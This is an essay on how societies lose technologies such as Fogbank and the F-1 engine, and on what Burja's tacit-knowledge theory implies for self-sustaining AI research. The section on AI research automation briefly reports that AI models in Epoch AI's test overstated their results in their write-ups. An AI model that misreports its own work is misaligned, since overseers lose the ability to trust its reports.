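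The survey lists only one technology as both unrecovered and unequalled, the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. Its place on the list is doubtful, because modern software composes music easily. Segato's method arguably belongs on the list, since the scale uses it to define grade 7.

Such a short list is good evidence that few past losses still matter. It is much weaker evidence that losses were rare, because it leaves out everything that people eventually recovered or replaced. Suppose a civilization loses one important technology every 20 years. If each takes 50 years to recover, two or three will be missing at any moment, but if each takes 500 years, 25 will be. A short list today could mean that losses are rare or that modern societies recover quickly. The list also leaves out anything in grade 8. Printers in the Middle East used cast tin plates between the ninth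 and fourteenth centuries, but later generations forgot the industry so completely that nobody could have listed it until historians recently rediscovered it.

### Fogbank and the F-1 engine

Recent cases matter more to the argument than ancient ones, because modern states have archives, laboratories and many engineers. The best-documented recent case is Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, outside experts think Fogbank is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, and that it sits between the bomb's two stages.

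The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided in 2000 to make Fogbank again so that it could refurbish the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO, found that the agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of production in the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing. Managers considered an easier substitute but rejected it, partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. The NNSA's review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

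The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

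The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulties of starting a complex process, made worse by retirements, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. The denial is hard to reconcile with an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's own journal that year, whose title NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* gives as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". As TWZ recounts the article, staff rebuilt the process from historical records, but their product lacked an impurity in the old material that turned out to be essential, and they had to add it back.

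The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, experienced staff could have kept Fogbank working by repeating their routine, but could not have explained why it worked. Burja's woodcarver similarly leaves out the pressure.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetence contributed as much to the trouble as the lack of trained staff. GAO's findings support this. GAO found that the agency had stopped funding the pilot plant for a time, and that the year's delay in opening the new plant closely matched the delay to the warhead. Burja sees an institution's inability to plan as part of how knowledge gets lost, so this explanation weakens his argument less than it might seem. The small scale of the loss is a bigger problem for his argument. The overrun was about 2% of the roughly $3.1 billion that the agency expected the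 W76 programme to cost, and production had resumed by 2008.

The F-1 engine of the Saturn V, which Burja also discusses, shows more clearly that records are not enough. NASA still has all the design documents, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Technically Lost*, despite a legend that it threw the blueprints away. But workers built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down, and engineers reached the design by repeatedly building, testing and altering parts. They never fully understood some of the engine's behaviour, including the thrust instability it once had. When NASA engineers took an old engine apart in the early 2010s, they had to scan it to design tools that fitted its bolts.

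*Technically Lost* overstates what happened when it describes the F-1 engine as almost entirely re-engineered in 2013. NASA test-fired the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps, but did not put the F-1 back into production. NASA has since used other engines to launch a rocket with more thrust than the Saturn V. For several decades, nobody had much reason to recover the original process.

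The survey's other modern examples are consumer products. McDonald's lost track of its original special sauce after changing the formula in 1991 and had to reconstruct it with a supplier in 2004. Polaroid's instant-film chemistry was lost after production ended in 2008, and enthusiasts had to develop a replacement. The common conditions for such losses are secrecy, trial-and-error design, unusual parts and a break in production. A break of little more than a decade can be enough.

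The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi anticipated much of this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers told them that the work depended on judgement that took years to acquire. The Soviet and British bomb programmes were further evidence. Soviet scientists took about four years after 1945 to test a bomb even though spies had given them the American design, and Britain took until 1952 even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These delays are an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later government would have to reinvent them.

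They did not claim that this would be permanent. People would still know that a bomb was possible, which removes one of the largest uncertainties the first designers faced. The United States has not fully tested the idea, because its laboratories kept designers employed on simulations and certifying old warheads after it stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Fogbank is a partial test, and it suggests that even one material can take most of a decade to recover.

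### How small populations can lose skills

Fortier-Dubois's exception for small, isolated groups has a mathematical basis. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled a population in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, most commonly by an amount α. The spread of their results depends on β, and a few surpass the teacher through luck or insight. The next generation then copies the most skilled of these learners.

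The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, which gives the expected change in average skill per generation for N learners:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners to choose from. Skill declines whenever the loss is larger, which happens when N is below this threshold:

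N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. An easier skill with a ratio of 5 needs about 83, and a harder one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. A group can therefore keep its simple skills while its difficult ones decay, even if every learner is as capable as before.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand people had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders did. Bone tools vanish from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and Tasmanians stopped eating scaled fish around the same time. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to sustain the more difficult crafts.

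The evidence that the Tasmanians lost technologies is weaker than the story suggests. Wooden tools rarely survive in the ground, so the absence of boomerangs at European contact does not show that Tasmanians once made them and forgot how. The popular claim that they lost the ability to make fire is probably wrong. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that their tools were adequate for the food available to them, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environment than on population. In his view, the Tasmanians had little need for the missing tools, which is also Fortier-Dubois's explanation.

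Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues attacked the model more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that population size has the predicted effect only under implausible conditions, and that the predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and living societies. The model's result depends heavily on whom learners copy. If each learner copied a parent instead of the best practitioner, average skill would change by −α + 0.577β, regardless of the population size N. Real learners probably do some of both. Henrich and other supporters rejected the critique, and Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more complex fishing tools. Population size may well affect cultural complexity, but the Tasmanian case is not secure proof that it does.

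Even if the model is right, a world of eight billion people could still lose technologies, because N is the number of people learning a particular skill from its best practitioners. Secrecy keeps that number very small for warhead chemistry, so a large world population protects Fogbank much less than it protects baking or bricklaying.

### How often, for how long, and whether modern societies are safer

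Both sides accept that people sometimes lose useful technology and later recover it. Kelly writes that forgotten technologies can be "resurrected", and Burja allows that overall progress can survive setbacks. They disagree about how often losses happen, how long they last, and whether today's larger population and better records have made such losses less likely.

Recent recoveries have been faster than older ones, but they are weak evidence that lost technology now returns sooner. Complex gearing took about 1,400 years to return and the scurvy cure about 50, while Fogbank was back in production less than 20 years after the old plant closed. However, any technology lost in 1990 and since recovered must have been lost for less than 40 years. All the modern recoveries also happened in rich countries with working laboratories, suppliers and governments, so they don't show how long recovery would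 take if those institutions failed together, which is the case that worries Burja.

Records protect technology better than they used to, because copies are easy to make and a fire in one library no longer destroys the only text. But even the F-1's complete files could not replace the people who built it. Whether size and record-keeping now prevent serious loss therefore depends on how much of modern technology relies on its builders as the F-1 did, which nobody has yet measured.

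## What the argument implies for forecasts of self-sustaining AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI progress to become self-sustaining within a few years, meaning that AI systems would do enough of the research to keep improving their successors with little human work. Burja holds that a technology lasts only while people train others to practise it, which conflicts with this forecast only if the practitioners have to be human.

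### What Burja has said about AI

The abstract of Burja's 2018 talk does not mention AI, although the series grew out of a discussion of AI safety. Burja applied his ideas about knowledge to AI at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, an interview from mid-2024 or later. He argued that AI progress differs from Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, because chip engineers understood the physics, whereas AI engineering is far ahead of theory. He compared large training runs to particle collider experiments and warned that "we could encounter scientific barriers at any point," though no such barrier has stopped progress since.

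Burja therefore said he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists rather than the one with the most computing power. He traced many of these scientists to older academic lineages, including Soviet mathematicians who worked out efficient methods on paper because they lacked good computers. In his view, companies have since hired nearly all the good AI scientists away from universities. He did not say who would train their successors, though his theory gives reason to worry about this.

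Burja linked fallen civilizations to AI in *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, a podcast interview from June 11, 2026. He gave our civilization a 30% chance of reaching the singularity, the point at which AI progress takes off, and a 70% chance that people thousands of years from now will see us as primitives who built data centres but stopped too soon. His main reason was that the forces that weakened earlier civilizations, and eventually eroded their knowledge, still act on ours.

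Besides decay, the 70% includes the chance that people misuse early AI so badly that they end civilization. Burja set no date by which the singularity must arrive. He is optimistic about AI itself. In March 2021 he argued in Palladium that the Industrial Revolution stopped before it was complete. He now thinks AI might restart it, because data centres need gas turbines, precision mirrors, steel and cement. Jaffee and Burja (2026), in *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI*, add that societies good at organising people and resources may have a lasting advantage.

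Burja does not base his odds on Greek fire or Roman concrete. What follows is a reconstruction of what such cases imply for AI.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A reader could take lost technologies as support for any of these claims:

- People could lose AI capabilities that they already have.
- AI progress could stall because the institutions behind it fail.
- AI progress will not become self-sustaining.

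Greek fire and Fogbank are evidence that societies can lose a capability, at least for a while. They are also relevant to whether AI progress could stall, since both disappeared after a state stopped paying for the work.

Burja's account of institutional decay suggests that it is usually slow. In From the New World's *Samo Burja Transcript*, he describes organisations whose founders designed them well for their time. Circumstances change, the founders leave, and nobody knows what to turn the organisation into. Meanwhile, every procedure acquires staff who benefit from keeping it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has yet had to outlive its founders' generation.

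Politics or finance could cause a stall much sooner. Burja's examples of futures we gave up are a nuclear-powered civilization and reusable rockets 40 or 50 years ago. People mostly chose not to pursue these, and forgot little. In June 2026, he also thought AI companies were perhaps a year or two from a serious financial mistake, because the same firms act as one another's customers, lenders and investors.

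Greek fire and Roman concrete provide very little evidence about self-sustaining progress, because neither could take over the work of making and using it, such as training siphon crews or searching for better ash. An AI system might be able to take over AI research, so a sceptic has to argue about that research directly, as Thorstad (2024) does in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.

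Self-sustaining AI progress could speed up or slow down, depending on two quantities that Byzantine history does not help estimate. In a simple model, each doubling of AI capability takes *b* times as much research as the last and makes research *s* times faster. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × *b*/*s* months. If *b* is 2 and *s* is 2.5, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months unless physical limits intervened. If *b* is 2.5 and *s* is 2, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, and the fifth takes about 29 months. AI could be doing all the research in both cases, so progress could be self-sustaining without being explosive.

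### How much the risk of collapse changes a forecast

The risk of collapse still matters to any forecast, because a collapse would stop AI research whoever was doing it. How much it matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If the chance of a collapse that halts progress is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding one for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk:

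| Yearly chance of collapse | Avoided for 2 years | Avoided for 10 years | Avoided for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 99.5% | 98% | 79% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |

The lowest rate comes from dividing the 12 dark ages in the Foresight Institute notice by roughly 5,000 years of recorded history. This estimate is very crude. Most of those collapses affected a single region, but AI progress depends on several regions, so trouble in any of them could interrupt it.

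The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, makes short-range forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Two years of a 1% yearly risk would lower a 50% forecast only to 49%. The group's ordinary revisions are much larger. One of its milestones is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. For a forecast about the year 2126, however, a 1% yearly risk would matter more than almost anything else.

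If Burja's 70% chance of failing to reach the singularity reflected only a constant risk of collapse, the same formula would put that risk at about 1.2% a year for a singularity a century away, about 11% for one ten years away, and about 45% for one two years away. Nobody could derive the last two figures from the history of dark ages. Anyone who accepts both Burja's odds and the AI Futures Project's dates must therefore be worried mainly about something faster than decay, such as war or the misuse of AI.

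### Where AI resembles the lost technologies

AI companies guard their methods, as the Byzantines guarded Greek fire. According to IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, researchers in the early 2010s normally shared their training datasets, but by 2020 the practice had fallen out of favour as companies such as OpenAI competed harder. The secrecy now extends to how fast the research is going. When the independent evaluator METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers' work.

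Burja says, however, that AI companies' secrets become "industry secrets" at most, because staff constantly move between the companies. In terms of Henrich's model, this spreads the learners across a whole industry, which makes a skill less likely to be lost. Hedge funds that train their own models on market data look more like the Byzantine arsenal because, as Burja's interviewer pointed out, they can make departing staff wait a long time before joining a competitor.

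Staff also have know-how that documents leave out. Burja gives examples from chipmaking. SMIC, a chipmaker in mainland China, employs retired engineers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC prints those chips with machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Chinese firms have hired retired ASML engineers to help copy the machines. The Chinese firms would need these engineers less if drawings were enough.

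The narrow supply chain for chips is probably the closest parallel to Greek fire, which the loss of one craft could disable. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on exceptionally smooth mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Losing either company would stop production of the best chips. But data centres could keep running on their existing chips for some years, so AI would stop growing long before it became unavailable.

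### Where AI differs

A trained model is far easier to preserve than a craft. It consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy them exactly, whereas an apprentice may miss a little of what the master knows. The weights also contain skills that nobody has put into words, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can use those skills without years of practice beside an expert.

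Burja sees a danger in how people store digital knowledge. A censor in 1500 could smash the printing presses but would probably miss some books in private collections. Today, he argues, a government with a powerful hacking AI could delete nearly every copy of a document on computers connected to the internet. Copies that all share the same weakness are a serious concern, and the remedy is to keep some offline. His other example, that a solar flare could erase the world's hard drives, is much weaker. A severe solar storm could damage power grids, but its magnetic effect at ground level is far too weak to erase a disk.

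People can have a model without knowing how to train a better one. Published methods help to supply that knowledge. Talisman, in *When the Commons Disappears*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technique that cut one of the main uses of memory in running a model by 93.3%. In December 2024, DeepSeek also became the first to document how to train a leading model using mostly eight-bit numbers, which saves memory and time. Talisman says that anyone with enough computing power could reproduce the approach.

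DeepSeek put the cost of the official training run at $5.576 million, excluding the earlier research and the experiments that tested which parts of the design mattered. Teams gain much of their tacit knowledge from that research and testing. A paper describes the version that worked, so a team that has only the paper may not know what to try when its own run fails. NASA's files on the F-1 engine similarly left out some of its builders' tacit knowledge.

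Open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download, make a complete loss even less likely. Burja says that users can get slightly worse performance "for basically free." The world would lose today's AI capabilities altogether only if it stopped making suitable chips for longer than the existing ones last, or lost computers and stored copies almost everywhere. It could lose the ability to make further progress much more easily, unless AI systems can do the research themselves.

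### How much AI research still needs people

The best evidence on whether AI progress can sustain itself comes from inside the AI companies, and it is mixed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This is strong evidence that AI already contributes a great deal, but research can go twice as fast with AI's help and still depend on people.

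In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is still a long way from running a project. If a project has five such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, the agent has about a 2% chance (0.46 to the power of 5) of completing all five without help. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real agents can retry and some failures are easy to spot, but it shows why people who can recognise and repair failures are still valuable. Their value could fall quickly as agents improve, since a 90% success rate would raise the chance to 59%.

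In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements can be true if AI helps a lot but rarely works alone.

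All these figures mix routine work with original work. Burja recognizes a living tradition by whether it produces masters who can extend it. The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing that in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so it is hard to tell how much they could have invented.

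As of late 2026, AI research still depends on a human tradition, though on a shrinking share of it. Burja's first premise, that advanced technology cannot work without people who have tacit knowledge, held for every technology in history. It would stop being true of AI research if AI systems acquired that knowledge themselves, and examples of lost crafts cannot show that they won't.

An institutional failure could stop even fully automated AI research if progress needs ever more chips, because the research would still depend on factories. It would matter much less if better algorithms are enough. Burja thinks that AI probably requires at least a hundredfold more computing power. He calls scaling the "most pro-human" hypothesis because it keeps AI dependent on chipmakers, power companies and the people who work for them. If new designs instead brought 10- to 50-fold improvements without special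 hardware, he thinks a small group could achieve the singularity alone.

### Whether people could forget how to do the research

Handing research to AI could also weaken the human tradition before AI is ready to replace it. Drawing on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, an essay in Electronic Book Review, warns that people who rely on a model's output may lose the knowledge on which the model was based. It gives the example of memorising a book about AI without understanding it, then reciting passages in debates until one comes out in the wrong place. Burja would call this a dead tradition. The essay's argument is general, and it offers no measurements.

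*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or patients could explain some of the drop.

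*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better than those who let it write the code. How people use AI therefore seems to matter a lot, and a company that wanted to keep its staff skilled could probably do so.

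Neither study looked at AI researchers, but the second is closer to their situation. Junior researchers learn by doing tasks that take two to four hours, and companies are now giving many of these tasks to agents. The juniors may never develop the judgement to notice that an agent's report is wrong, which matters if agents overstate their results as they did in Epoch AI's test.

How dangerous this is depends on how long the handover takes. Most of today's senior researchers will work for another 20 or 30 years. If AI can replace them by 2030, people will still know how to do the research when AI takes it over. A long plateau, in which agents can replace junior researchers but not senior ones, would be worse. Companies could then save money for two decades by training nobody, until the last people able to do the hardest work retired, as the experts on Fogbank did.
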